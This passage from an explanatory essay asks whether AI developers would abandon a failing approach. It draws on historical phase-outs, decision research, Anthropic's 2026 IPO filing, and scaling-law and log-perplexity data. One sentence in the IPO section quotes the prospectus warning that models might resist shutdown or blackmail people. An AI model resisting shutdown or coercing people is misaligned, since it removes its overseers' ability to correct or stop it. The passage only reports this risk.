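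There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible digests, but finding a collision takes far fewer attempts because each new message can match any earlier one. After n messages, an attacker has about n²/2 pairs, each with a 1 in 2¹⁶⁰ chance of matching. A match becomes likely when n² is roughly 2¹⁶⁰, so n is roughly 2⁸⁰. Anyone who can find collisions in far fewer steps has found a weakness in the function.

In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a way to find two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash in about 2⁶⁹ steps, 2,048 times fewer than expected. This still took more computing than anyone could manage in practice. But cryptographers know that attacks improve and computers get cheaper, so the result gave them a good reason to leave SHA-1 before anyone had broken it in practice.

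NIST had specified a substitute, the SHA-2 family, which produces longer digests, before the attack appeared. In March 2006 it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical, and to use SHA-2 for them after 2010. NIST's online list of past policies (NIST, 2022) shows that the switch was slow, with NIST still telling agencies in August 2015 that they should stop.

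Websites were also slow to abandon SHA-1. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a small file signed by a company called a certificate authority. Owners had little reason to replace a SHA-1 certificate while every browser accepted it, and if only one browser had rejected such certificates, its users would have thought it was broken. But relying on a weak hash function was dangerous. In 2008 researchers used collisions in MD5, an older hash function, to forge the credentials of a certificate authority, which would have let them impersonate almost any website.

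In 2012 Bruce Schneier, a security writer, published an estimate by Jesse Walker of Intel that a SHA-1 collision would cost about $700,000 in computing by 2015 and $173,000 by 2018. In November 2013 Microsoft announced that Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 certificates for websites at the start of 2017. In September 2014 Google published a schedule for increasingly prominent warnings in its Chrome browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, published a similar plan. The certificate authorities and browser makers then agreed that the authorities would stop issuing new SHA-1 certificates from January 2016.

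Some firms tried to get more time. In October 2015 Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, proposed letting authorities issue SHA-1 certificates through 2016 for customers who could not switch in time. That same month Marc Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin published a partial attack and estimated that a full collision would cost between $75,000 and $120,000 in rented computing, less than Walker's estimate for 2018. Symantec's proposal was withdrawn.

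Websites had almost finished switching away from SHA-1 when the first public collision appeared in February 2017. Researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. This took about 2⁶³ computations, 64 times fewer than the 2005 estimate. Chrome had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public authorities in January, and Firefox was doing the same. Microsoft missed its own deadline and followed in May.

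The other uses have lasted much longer. In December 2022 NIST set a deadline of 31 December 2030 for removing SHA-1 from all applications that protect new information. After that date the federal government will be barred from buying security modules that still use it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST to Scrap SHA-1 Algorithm by 2030*. The deadline falls 25 years after the first serious attack, although everyone had a working replacement from the start.

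The dispute was manageable because other experts could recalculate the figure at issue, the cost of an attack. Symantec could argue that its customers needed another year, but it could not easily claim that criminals could not afford a $100,000 attack. A handful of browser makers could also impose the dates on every website. And the change cost the industry little, since certificate authorities could sell SHA-2 certificates to the same customers.

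AI researchers have no agreed equivalent of the 2⁸⁰ figure for a language model. They can count how often a model misbehaves on a test, but they disagree about what rate would make the whole approach unacceptable and whether the test covers the most important failures. A developer that wanted to set a date for abandoning the approach would therefore have trouble justifying its choice.

### Biologists turn against mirror life

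Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, but some biologists had been working towards it out of curiosity and because mirror molecules might make useful drugs.

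In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create a mirror organism. They published the paper in the journal Science, along with a 299-page technical report. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to react to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it. It could feed on nutrients that have no handedness, spread through soil and water, and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

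Some of the 38 had a long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology, which they expected to become possible within 10 to 30 years. They were publicly warning against their own line of work before it had hurt anyone. Of all the cases, this one comes closest to researchers declaring that their own aim was a mistake.

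Their evidence was indirect. Experiments show, for example, that the immune system handles mirror proteins poorly and that common bacteria can grow on nutrients without handedness. But nobody can test the main claim without making the organism, so the group reversed the usual burden of proof and said that mirror bacteria should not be created unless compelling evidence emerged that they were safe.

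They asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders to say that they would not pay for it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. They proposed no new restrictions on mirror molecules for drugs and research, and wanted most work on synthetic cells to continue. A biologist in this field could accept these limits and continue most of their laboratory's work.

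The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes how institutions took up the idea over the next two years. In March 2026 scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium. In July the United States prohibited federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) from ASPR, the part of the US health department that prepares for emergencies, includes the creation of mirror organisms in that category. Scientists and policymakers met in Singapore in late September to work on further recommendations.

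None of this amounts to a global ban. The US rule does not cover all privately funded work, and CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, says that stopping all such research would take new legislation. James Smith, a co-author of the Science paper, told 80,000 Hours that people estimate making mirror life would cost roughly $500 million to $1 billion. That is far too much for an ordinary laboratory but within reach of a government or a very rich person.

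Scientists still disagree, mostly about how early in the development of a mirror cell the restrictions should begin. A cheap method for making large mirror proteins, for example, would help drug companies but would also be a step towards a mirror cell. Others doubt that the danger is as great as the group fears. British scientific advisers noted that a mirror bacterium might evade the immune system but also have more difficulty infecting ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language summary of the debate.

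The mirror life case is a reason to hope that AI researchers might give up an approach because of an argument. It is weaker evidence about companies, since nobody was selling mirror bacteria or had borrowed money to build them. The group also thought that the benefits were small and that chemists could make most of the useful molecules in other ways, while very few people in AI would say the same about language models.

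### Face recognition in June 2020

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software. Two days later, Amazon barred police from using its system, Rekognition, for a year. The next day, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

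The evidence had been public since 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems were wrong at most 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. A later study found similar problems in Amazon's system, and Amazon disputed its methods. In December 2019 NIST reported that many face recognition programs produced far more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. By the first week of June 2020, selling surveillance tools to the police had become embarrassing, though no important new measurement appeared that week.

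The companies had no agreement, but their announcements followed one another so quickly that each seems to have put pressure on the next company. They also had little money at stake, because police sales were a tiny part of all three businesses. Microsoft said that it was not selling face recognition to US police departments at the time, so it was promising not to start.

Parts of the retreat have lasted. Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in May 2021. In 2024 Microsoft changed the terms of its Azure OpenAI service to ban American police from using it for face recognition. IBM's 2020 commitment was narrower than it sounded. In 2023 journalists reported that the company had signed a contract worth about £55 million with the British government for a biometrics system that would include face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said the contract was consistent with its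 commitment because the system was not general-purpose.

Three well-known companies stopped selling facial recognition to the police, but this did little to prevent the police use that critics objected to. Specialist firms such as Clearview AI and NEC kept selling it, and Congress did not pass the national law that Amazon and Microsoft had asked for. If two or three AI developers stopped training larger models, the others could similarly take their place.

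### Conditions in the four cases

People remember industries that gave up a technology better than they remember failed attempts, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often joint withdrawal happens. They do show the conditions under which industries withdrew, and how the lasting withdrawals differed from the partial ones.

The phase-outs of CFCs and SHA-1 each had an enforceable rule that eventually covered almost everyone, and outsiders could check compliance. Anyone can inspect a website's certificate, and scientists can measure CFCs in the air. The Daily Climate's *Ozone and alcohol* reports that these measurements revealed illegal production of CFC-11 decades after the treaty, with many clues pointing to China. Face recognition had no national rule and no easy way to check compliance, and others quickly filled the gap the three companies left.

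In all four cases, the people who withdrew could do without what they gave up. Language models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta have other sources of income, so in this respect they are closer to DuPont.

| Condition | CFCs | SHA-1 | Mirror life | Police face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that those withdrawing accepted | Present by March 1988 | Present from 2005 | Partly present: theory and indirect experiments | Partly present: Amazon disputed some of it |
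| A substitute at the time of the decision | Partly present: known chemicals, years from the market | Present: SHA-2 | Present for most uses: mirror molecules made by chemists | Absent |
| A small loss for those withdrawing | Present: about 2% of DuPont's sales | Present | Present: no product existed | Present |
| A chance to profit from the change | Present | Partly present: sales of new certificates | Absent | Absent, apart from good publicity |
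| A binding rule or enforced deadline | Present: the Montreal Protocol | Present: the browser makers' dates | Partly present: limits on US federal funding | Absent at national level |
| Coverage of nearly all suppliers | Present after 1990 | Present for public websites | Absent | Absent |
| An easy way for outsiders to check | Present: air measurements | Present: public certificates | Absent | Absent |
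| A public change of mind about the technology | Present: DuPont cited new evidence | Present, but nobody had to take the blame | Present: former supporters opposed it | Partly present: IBM objected to some uses |

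## Why developers are slow to admit that an approach is wrong

A developer whose approach was failing would have several reasons to keep defending it, most of which require no dishonesty. Psychologists and economists have studied these reasons for about fifty years, mainly in students, managers and scientists outside AI. The evidence for some of them is weaker than commonly thought, and several would delay a public admission without delaying the change of approach.

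### Putting more into a failing choice

Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing plan because one is responsible for choosing it. It is a mistake because the money already spent cannot be recovered. If finishing a product will cost $20 million and earn $15 million, a company should stop, whether it has spent $5 million or $500 million.

The idea comes from Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), an experiment in which 240 business students played an executive at a struggling company. About half of them chose which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million for research and development, and the rest learned that someone else had chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either better or worse than the other, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the first choice gave their division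 about $13 million after bad results and $9.2 million after good ones. The difference was smaller among students who had not made the choice.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) used Staw's figures but changed the decision to one about advertising or product design, and found little sign of the effect in 365 people. In the first experiment, people gave their original choice 57.8% of the money after bad results and 58.8% after good ones. The paper also pointed out that Staw's students had too little information to know which division deserved the money, so his experiment could not show that anyone had chosen badly.

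*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) used Staw's scenario in Polish, with about 50% more participants than he had. Participants gave more to the successful division, regardless of who had made the first choice. But the study involved no real money and left out a step in which Staw's students had to justify their first choice in writing. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used the methods of experimental economics and found that responsibility changed how people reacted to bad news when the news came with a financial loss. The most recent attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports "partial support" for Staw.

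The effect probably exists under some conditions, but Staw's percentages are a poor basis for predicting what a chief executive will do. AI executives meet the conditions in Martens and Orzen's experiment, since they chose the approach and would lose money if it failed. But they have far more information than Staw's students, and clear information seems to weaken the effect. Geologists deciding whether to keep drilling for oil became less willing to pay as the number of dry wells grew.

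The way people come to reinvest in a failing choice may matter more here than how often they do it. In *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012), participants could look up extra information before deciding whether to reinvest. Those responsible for a failing choice did not seek out more evidence for reinvesting than others did, but they judged such evidence more favourably. A developer might therefore run fair tests of its models and still interpret the results too generously.

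One proposed remedy is to let someone who did not choose an approach decide whether to continue it. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organisation and found support for it under some conditions. At an AI company, it would mean letting someone other than the founders decide whether to keep training the same kind of model.

### Protecting a reputation

Managers can also persist with a bad project out of rational self-interest. In a 1989 mathematical model by Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut, a manager who drops a project reveals that they chose badly, and outsiders then think less of their judgement.

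Suppose half of all managers are good judges, who pick the right project 90% of the time, and the other half pick it 50% of the time. Out of 100 managers, 5 good judges and 25 poor ones will pick the wrong project. An outsider who sees a manager drop a project should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that this manager is a good judge from 50% to about 17% (5 in 30). The manager may prefer to carry on and hope for better luck, even if this costs the company money.

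This works only while the manager knows something that outsiders do not. Intel could not hide its failure to release a 4 GHz chip. An AI developer can hide a disappointing training run much more easily, because nobody outside the company knows what the run was supposed to achieve. The model therefore predicts that managers will be more stubborn about private failures than about public ones. It describes only their incentives, though, and does not show how many managers behave this way.

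Persistence may even make people seem more trustworthy. In *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021), participants read about a chief executive whose company had finished 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one. They rated the executive as more honest and better-intentioned if he finished the product than if he cut his losses. In a second experiment, participants could give some of their own money to a partner, who could return a share or keep it all. They gave 29% more to partners who had chosen to finish the product than to those who had chosen to abandon it.

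These were small sums among strangers online, a very different situation from that of a company with thousands of investors. People were also no more likely to persist when Dorison and colleagues told them that others would see their decision. That is some evidence against the idea that people persist deliberately to look good to others, although they may have learned long ago that quitting looks bad.

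David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein described another reputational problem in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). In their model, good managers tend to reach the same conclusion because they see signs of the same truth, while poor managers guess. A manager who disagrees with the others therefore looks like a poor one. If they all make the same choice and it fails, outsiders mostly blame bad luck. So a manager may copy the others despite private information that they are wrong.

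If language models disappointed everyone at once, no single chief executive would look much worse than the rest, but one who gave them up alone and was wrong would look foolish for years. This encourages herding, which would delay the first exit but could speed up later ones. Once one or two respected companies had left, staying would seem eccentric, and the others might leave quickly, much as IBM, Amazon and Microsoft backed away from police face recognition within four days.

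### When the leading scientists stay

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a version of this claim in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). Among nearly 13,000 elite life scientists, they identified 452 who had died while still active in research. They compared the narrow fields those scientists had worked in with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive.

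After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published much less in that scientist's field, while people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars controlled grants or journals when they died, so they had probably not been blocking rivals directly. It seems more likely that outsiders saw little point in challenging a dominant figure and a close circle of colleagues.

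An 8% increase is noticeable but modest, and it does not prove that the star scientists had been wrong. Still, it suggests that a field explores fewer new directions while its most eminent people remain in charge.

The people who chose the current approach are still in charge at Anthropic. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI published the measurements that persuaded much of the industry to train ever larger language models. These four later co-founded Anthropic. They are now its chief science officer, chief architect, chief compute officer and chief executive, and each had a fortune of about $20 billion at the price of Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). The founders also control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a single special share, as the blogger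 thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. This makes it hard for anyone else to take over the decision about whether to abandon the approach.

That control could also help them change course, because shareholders could not easily dismiss them for it. Outsiders in AI are also better off than young biologists were. A biologist with an unpopular idea needs approval from a grant panel that may be full of the star's friends, while an AI researcher can leave, start a company and raise money from investors outside the field.

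### Waiting for the others to switch

Firms can get stuck with an old technology even when they all want to leave it. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner called this "excess inertia" in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). It can happen when a technology is worth more to each firm if other firms use it too, because they can share suppliers, software and trained workers.

Take two firms that must decide at the same time. The numbers are invented, and each entry is what one firm earns.

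| | Rival stays with the old technology | Rival switches to the new one |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm stays** | 10 | 6 |
| **Firm switches** | 4 | 14 |

Both firms would earn more if both switched, 14 each instead of 10. But if only one switches, it earns 4 and its rival earns 6. Let p be the probability that the rival switches. Switching then earns 14p + 4(1 − p) on average, which is 4 + 10p. Staying earns 6p + 10(1 − p), which is 10 − 4p. Switching earns more only if p is greater than 3/7, or about 43%. A firm that gives its rival a 40% chance of switching should therefore stay, and if the rival makes the same estimate, both will go on earning 10.

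The problem gets worse with more developers. Suppose there are five, and the new technology earns 14 only if all five adopt it. If the other four decide independently, each must be about 81% likely to switch before the probability that all four switch exceeds 3/7.

Firms can abandon the old technology together if they move one after another and know each other's preferences. Once the first firm switches, the second earns 14 by following or 6 by staying, so it follows. The first firm can predict this, so it switches. Farrell and Saloner proved that firms with the same preferences do not get stuck under these conditions. But suppose the first firm is unsure about its rival and thinks there is a probability q that it will follow. The first firm then expects to earn 4 + 10q by switching, compared with 10 if both stay, so it should switch only if q is more than 60%. Two firms could therefore both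 prefer the new technology and still each wait for the other to switch first.

Talking helps if both firms prefer the new technology, since neither gains by lying about its preference. It can make matters worse if one firm prefers the old technology, because that firm can discourage the other from switching by announcing that it never will.

Whether this game describes AI depends mostly on what happens to a developer that switches alone. If the new method is clearly better, that developer might earn 12 instead of 4, and switching would then be the better choice whatever its rival did. The chipmakers that moved to multi-core processors were in roughly this position. AI developers share software, chips and published research, which favours the common approach, but probably not enough to keep them all from adopting a plainly superior model.

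If a safer method produced weaker models, a firm that kept the old method might win the switcher's customers and earn 16 instead of 6. Staying would then earn 10 + 6p and switching 4 + 10p, so a firm would earn more by staying even if its rival was certain to switch. Reassuring each firm that the other will switch would not help, because each wants the other to switch while it stays. Anthropic seems to think it is in a similar position. On thezvi's reading of its prospectus, the company will not slow its most advanced work on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

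### Contracts, chips and the hardware lottery

Anthropic has so far spent surprisingly little money, so the common claim that AI companies have sunk too much into language models to turn back fits it poorly. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion, and it still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, put its cloud computing agreements at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. They include $111 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) also reports up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* reports a five-year equipment lease of $125.2 billion.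 An earlier draft of the prospectus gave $518 billion for data centres and chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), while thezvi counts roughly $800 billion of commitments in the final version. These totals cover different dates and contracts, so they should not be added together. The largest equals about ten years of revenue at the annual rate of $81 billion that Anthropic had reached by the end of October.

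Once Anthropic has paid for computing power, using it is nearly free, which favours any method that needs a lot of it. This doesn't favour transformers in particular, because Anthropic has to pay the bill either way and could keep its data centres busy with a different kind of large neural network. A method that needed a tenth of the computing power would be awkward for a company with ten years of contracts, though it would help a new company a great deal.

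The contracts also make it dangerous to alarm customers. Anthropic charges mostly by use, but many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so it could default on some of its financing if it grows more slowly than it expects, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If the company said that its approach was a dead end before it had a new product to sell, it might lose customers and still owe those fixed costs.

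Some of those bills go to Google and SpaceXAI, which sell Anthropic computing power and compete with it by training their own leading models. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns nearly 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth about $149 billion at the offer price. Alphabet would therefore lose in several ways if Anthropic publicly declared language models a failure.

Hardware affects which ideas researchers pursue. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if another idea is better in principle. The available hardware held neural networks back for decades, until researchers began training them on graphics chips made for video games.

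Today's AI chips suit transformers and other networks that mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Designs that work differently can run slowly enough to put researchers off before anyone knows how good they are. This happened to capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton promoted in 2017 for recognising objects. Researchers can sometimes adapt a design to the chips. Mamba's inventors, whose design keeps a running summary of the text, rewrote its central calculation in 2024 so that most of it became table multiplication, and that step ran two to eight times faster. A design that nobody can rewrite this way remains costly to try.

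### What a listed company has to disclose

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The banks then used their option to buy more shares, which raised the total to about $93.5 billion, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). The shares closed at about $97 on the first day. Google and Meta were already public and SpaceX listed in June, so OpenAI is now the only leading developer that is not publicly traded. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) predicts that OpenAI will list as early as 2027.

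US law gives a company strong reasons to be frank when it first sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated a material fact or left out one that investors needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The statement has to be accurate on the day it takes effect, which was 18 November for Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026).

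If Anthropic's leaders had privately concluded by then that their approach was failing, keeping quiet would have been very risky. Warnings fill 93 of the 335 pages in the company's prospectus. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that SpaceX's warnings filled only 38 pages. Anthropic told investors that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people.

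These warnings mostly describe things that could happen, so few are admissions. The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A company is harder to sue over a harm it warned investors about, so its lawyers have good reason to list more risks. This protection has limits. A federal appeals court in San Francisco let investors sue Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 for describing a risk as hypothetical when, the investors said, it had already come true.

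Other rules encourage companies to stay silent. Companies preparing to list have to be careful about public statements that could look like an attempt to sell shares early. In June, Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft registration statement in a few sentences, without giving a price or a number of shares. After listing, a company does not have to publish every important fact as soon as it learns it, but it must file regular reports, report certain events promptly, and avoid misleading people in what it does say.

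Opinions also get some protection. The US Supreme Court decided in 2015 that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts that undermine it. An executive who believes it can safely write "we believe larger models will keep improving", as long as the company is not hiding contrary evidence. This rule may discourage people from putting their doubts in writing.

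A public admission would also lead investors to ask when the company first knew. If it had praised its approach for a year after its researchers lost faith in it, the admission would help anyone suing over those statements, and perhaps people suing over harm from its models. This legal risk grows the longer a company waits, which gives it a reason to admit a mistake early but makes it less likely to do so once it has delayed.

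A listed company would find it hard to abandon its approach in complete secrecy. It generally must report within four business days if it decides to close down an activity at a material cost, or concludes that an important asset has lost much of its value. Anthropic could argue about transformers internally for months, but if it abandoned a $100 billion data-centre commitment, investors would probably find out within days.

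### Why the change may come before the admission

Most of these pressures discourage a company from saying that its old choice was wrong. It can escape much of this pressure by calling the change an upgrade, as Google did when it replaced its translation system in 2016. The manager in Kanodia's model can't drop a project without revealing a mistake, but a developer that introduces a new architecture as its next great model reveals very little, and most customers would be pleased. A developer could therefore change course quickly even if it was slow to admit a failure, and anyone waiting for an admission would miss the change.

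Investors sometimes reward a company for openly admitting that its approach was wrong. In September 2012, four months after Facebook listed its shares, Mark Zuckerberg said that the company's biggest mistake had been to bet too heavily on HTML5, a web technology, for its mobile apps. The shares rose the next day. The timing helped, because Facebook had already released a faster iPhone app built with Apple's own tools. Intel also had a working replacement when Craig Barrett apologized.

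The experiments by Dorison and colleagues support the opposite conclusion, but less strongly than they first appear to. Participants thought the executive who cut his losses was less honest, but not clearly less able (3.97 against 4.13), so an investor who mainly wants competent management might forgive him. Having alternatives also seems to make stopping easier, since business students in another experiment escalated less when other investments were available.

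Some people gain by declaring the current approach finished. A researcher who leaves a large developer to start a new laboratory has to persuade investors that it is needed, which is easier if they believe the leading companies are heading for a dead end. Such researchers may be right, and many of them hold the view sincerely. Yann LeCun criticised large language models for years while he worked at Meta, which was spending heavily on them, and then left to found a company with a different approach. His criticism from before he left deserves more weight than what he has said since, although even at Meta he was promoting his own alternative.

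### How far to discount each side

A statement is good evidence if the speaker would have been unlikely to make it if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the current approach has a deep fault. The percentages in the table are invented, and each row starts again from 10%.

| Statement | Chance of hearing it if there is a deep fault | Chance if there is none | New probability of a deep fault |
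|---|---|---|---|
| A developer says its approach is sound | 90% | 98% | 9% |
| A prospectus warns that the approach may fail | 95% | 90% | 10% |
| The founder of a rival laboratory says the approach is dead | 98% | 90% | 11% |
| A senior researcher who still holds shares in a developer says the approach has a deep fault | 10% | 1% | 53% |

The first three speakers would say much the same thing whether or not it was true, so the reader learns almost nothing from them. The shareholding researcher's statement is far more informative because it could cost them a lot of money. It still needs checking, since the researcher could be honest but mistaken. And if they announce a new company a month later, their statement is no more informative than the rival founder's.

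Evidence that either side publishes can still be useful if others can check it. A rival founder's claim that language models have stopped improving is more useful if it comes with a test that anyone can run, or a prediction that could be proved false by a set date. The experiments by Schultze and colleagues are a reason to give developers' raw test results more weight than their commentary on those results.

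## Testing the claim that current methods have stopped improving

Critics and journalists have declared several times that language models have stopped improving, most prominently in late 2024. They often treat three claims as one: that progress has stopped, that the current approach will never reach human-level generality, and that a better approach exists. These claims need separate tests, because a better approach could exist even if the current one is still improving quickly.

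### What a scaling law predicts

Much of the industry's confidence in larger models came from scaling laws. A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's prediction error to the computing power spent on training it. Researchers fit it to past training runs and then use it to predict larger ones. A common form is

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

where L is the log-perplexity (the average error on text the model has not seen), C is the computing power, and a and b are positive numbers estimated from the data. E is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited computing power. It is above zero because nobody can know for certain whether the next word of a letter will be "glad" or "happy".

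Under this law, improvement slows from the start. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated b at about 0.05, using a version without a floor. Ten times the computing power then reduces the error by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase reduces the remaining error by another 11%. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, complained that xAI's Grok 3 still made elementary mistakes despite using 15 times the computing power of Grok 2. If all the extra computing had gone into pretraining, Kaplan's figures would predict an error only 13% lower. A disappointing model is therefore compatible with the scaling law, which fails only if the error is clearly higher than the curve predicted.

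The unknown floor makes it hard to tell how much room for improvement is left. Suppose researchers measure an error of 1.00, and then 0.90 with ten times the computing power. Both of these invented curves fit the two measurements exactly:

| Floor (E) | Original computing | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

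On the first curve the developer has used up a fifth of the possible improvement, and on the second it has used up half. A third measurement could distinguish between the curves if nothing else changed, but developers also change the data and the training method between models. Estimates of the floor are uncertain even under better conditions. In 2022, DeepMind researchers estimated the floor, E, at 1.69 for their text after more than 400 training runs. Two years later, Epoch AI researchers reconstructed much of the data from a published chart and got about 1.82.

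A small drop in average error can also matter more than it seems, because the error is per token and the differences add up. If the average falls by 0.01, a passage of 1,000 tokens becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more probable. No formula converts this into skill at a job, though. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress on the measure to slow near the floor while smaller gains bring larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, we can't tell from a flattening curve alone whether models are about to get much better or the method is nearly exhausted.

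### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

In November 2026 Pachocki published measurements that developers usually keep secret. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onward, measured after pretraining and before the later stages. The test data is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the models did not train on, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki wanted other developers to publish their measurements and to agree on limits based partly on log-perplexity.

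| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What it could do, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Reason productively in a chain of thought |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

The perplexity column assumes natural logarithms, which are standard. A perplexity of 2.7 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%.

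OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and Pachocki says the breakthroughs began once it upgraded to the model at 0.76. He also says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. A prediction this vague is almost impossible to refute, so the series is more useful as a record of progress than as a forecast. thezvi also doubts that the lower error explains the leap in mathematics, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

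The scores depend on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Lambert points out in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the vocabulary size alone can reduce perplexity. OpenAI introduced a new tokeniser with GPT-4o in 2024, and its graph may not correct for the change. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokeniser and 950 longer ones under the new. If the old model's log-perplexity averages 0.91 per token, its total error is 910. A new model that predicts the file equally well has the same total error but a higher average, 910 ÷ 950 = 0.96. If the new model averages 0.91 instead, its total error is about 5% lower, but an uncorrected graph would show no improvement.

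Measuring the error per byte of text would remove this problem, because a file has the same number of bytes however a tokeniser divides it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this when he published a score of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base. That is close to the score of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable only because both companies use the same tokeniser and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same private test data.

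OpenAI admits that the test set is small. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, it is also all code, which Pachocki concedes is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-3. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) had already criticised the habit of measuring perplexity on one undivided collection in *Paloma*, and built a test from 546 separate domains. Training a model on more code like OpenAI's could greatly improve its score on OpenAI's test without making it any better at law or medicine. Google DeepMind researchers add that a low score does not prove a model's answers are accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

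Log-perplexity leaves out reasoning, which is its most serious limitation for judging whether AI has stopped improving. As Pachocki acknowledges, a chain of thought makes a model far more capable without lowering its log-perplexity. The log-perplexity of a developer's models could therefore stay flat for years while its products got much better, which is roughly what happened after 2023.

### The slowdown of late 2024

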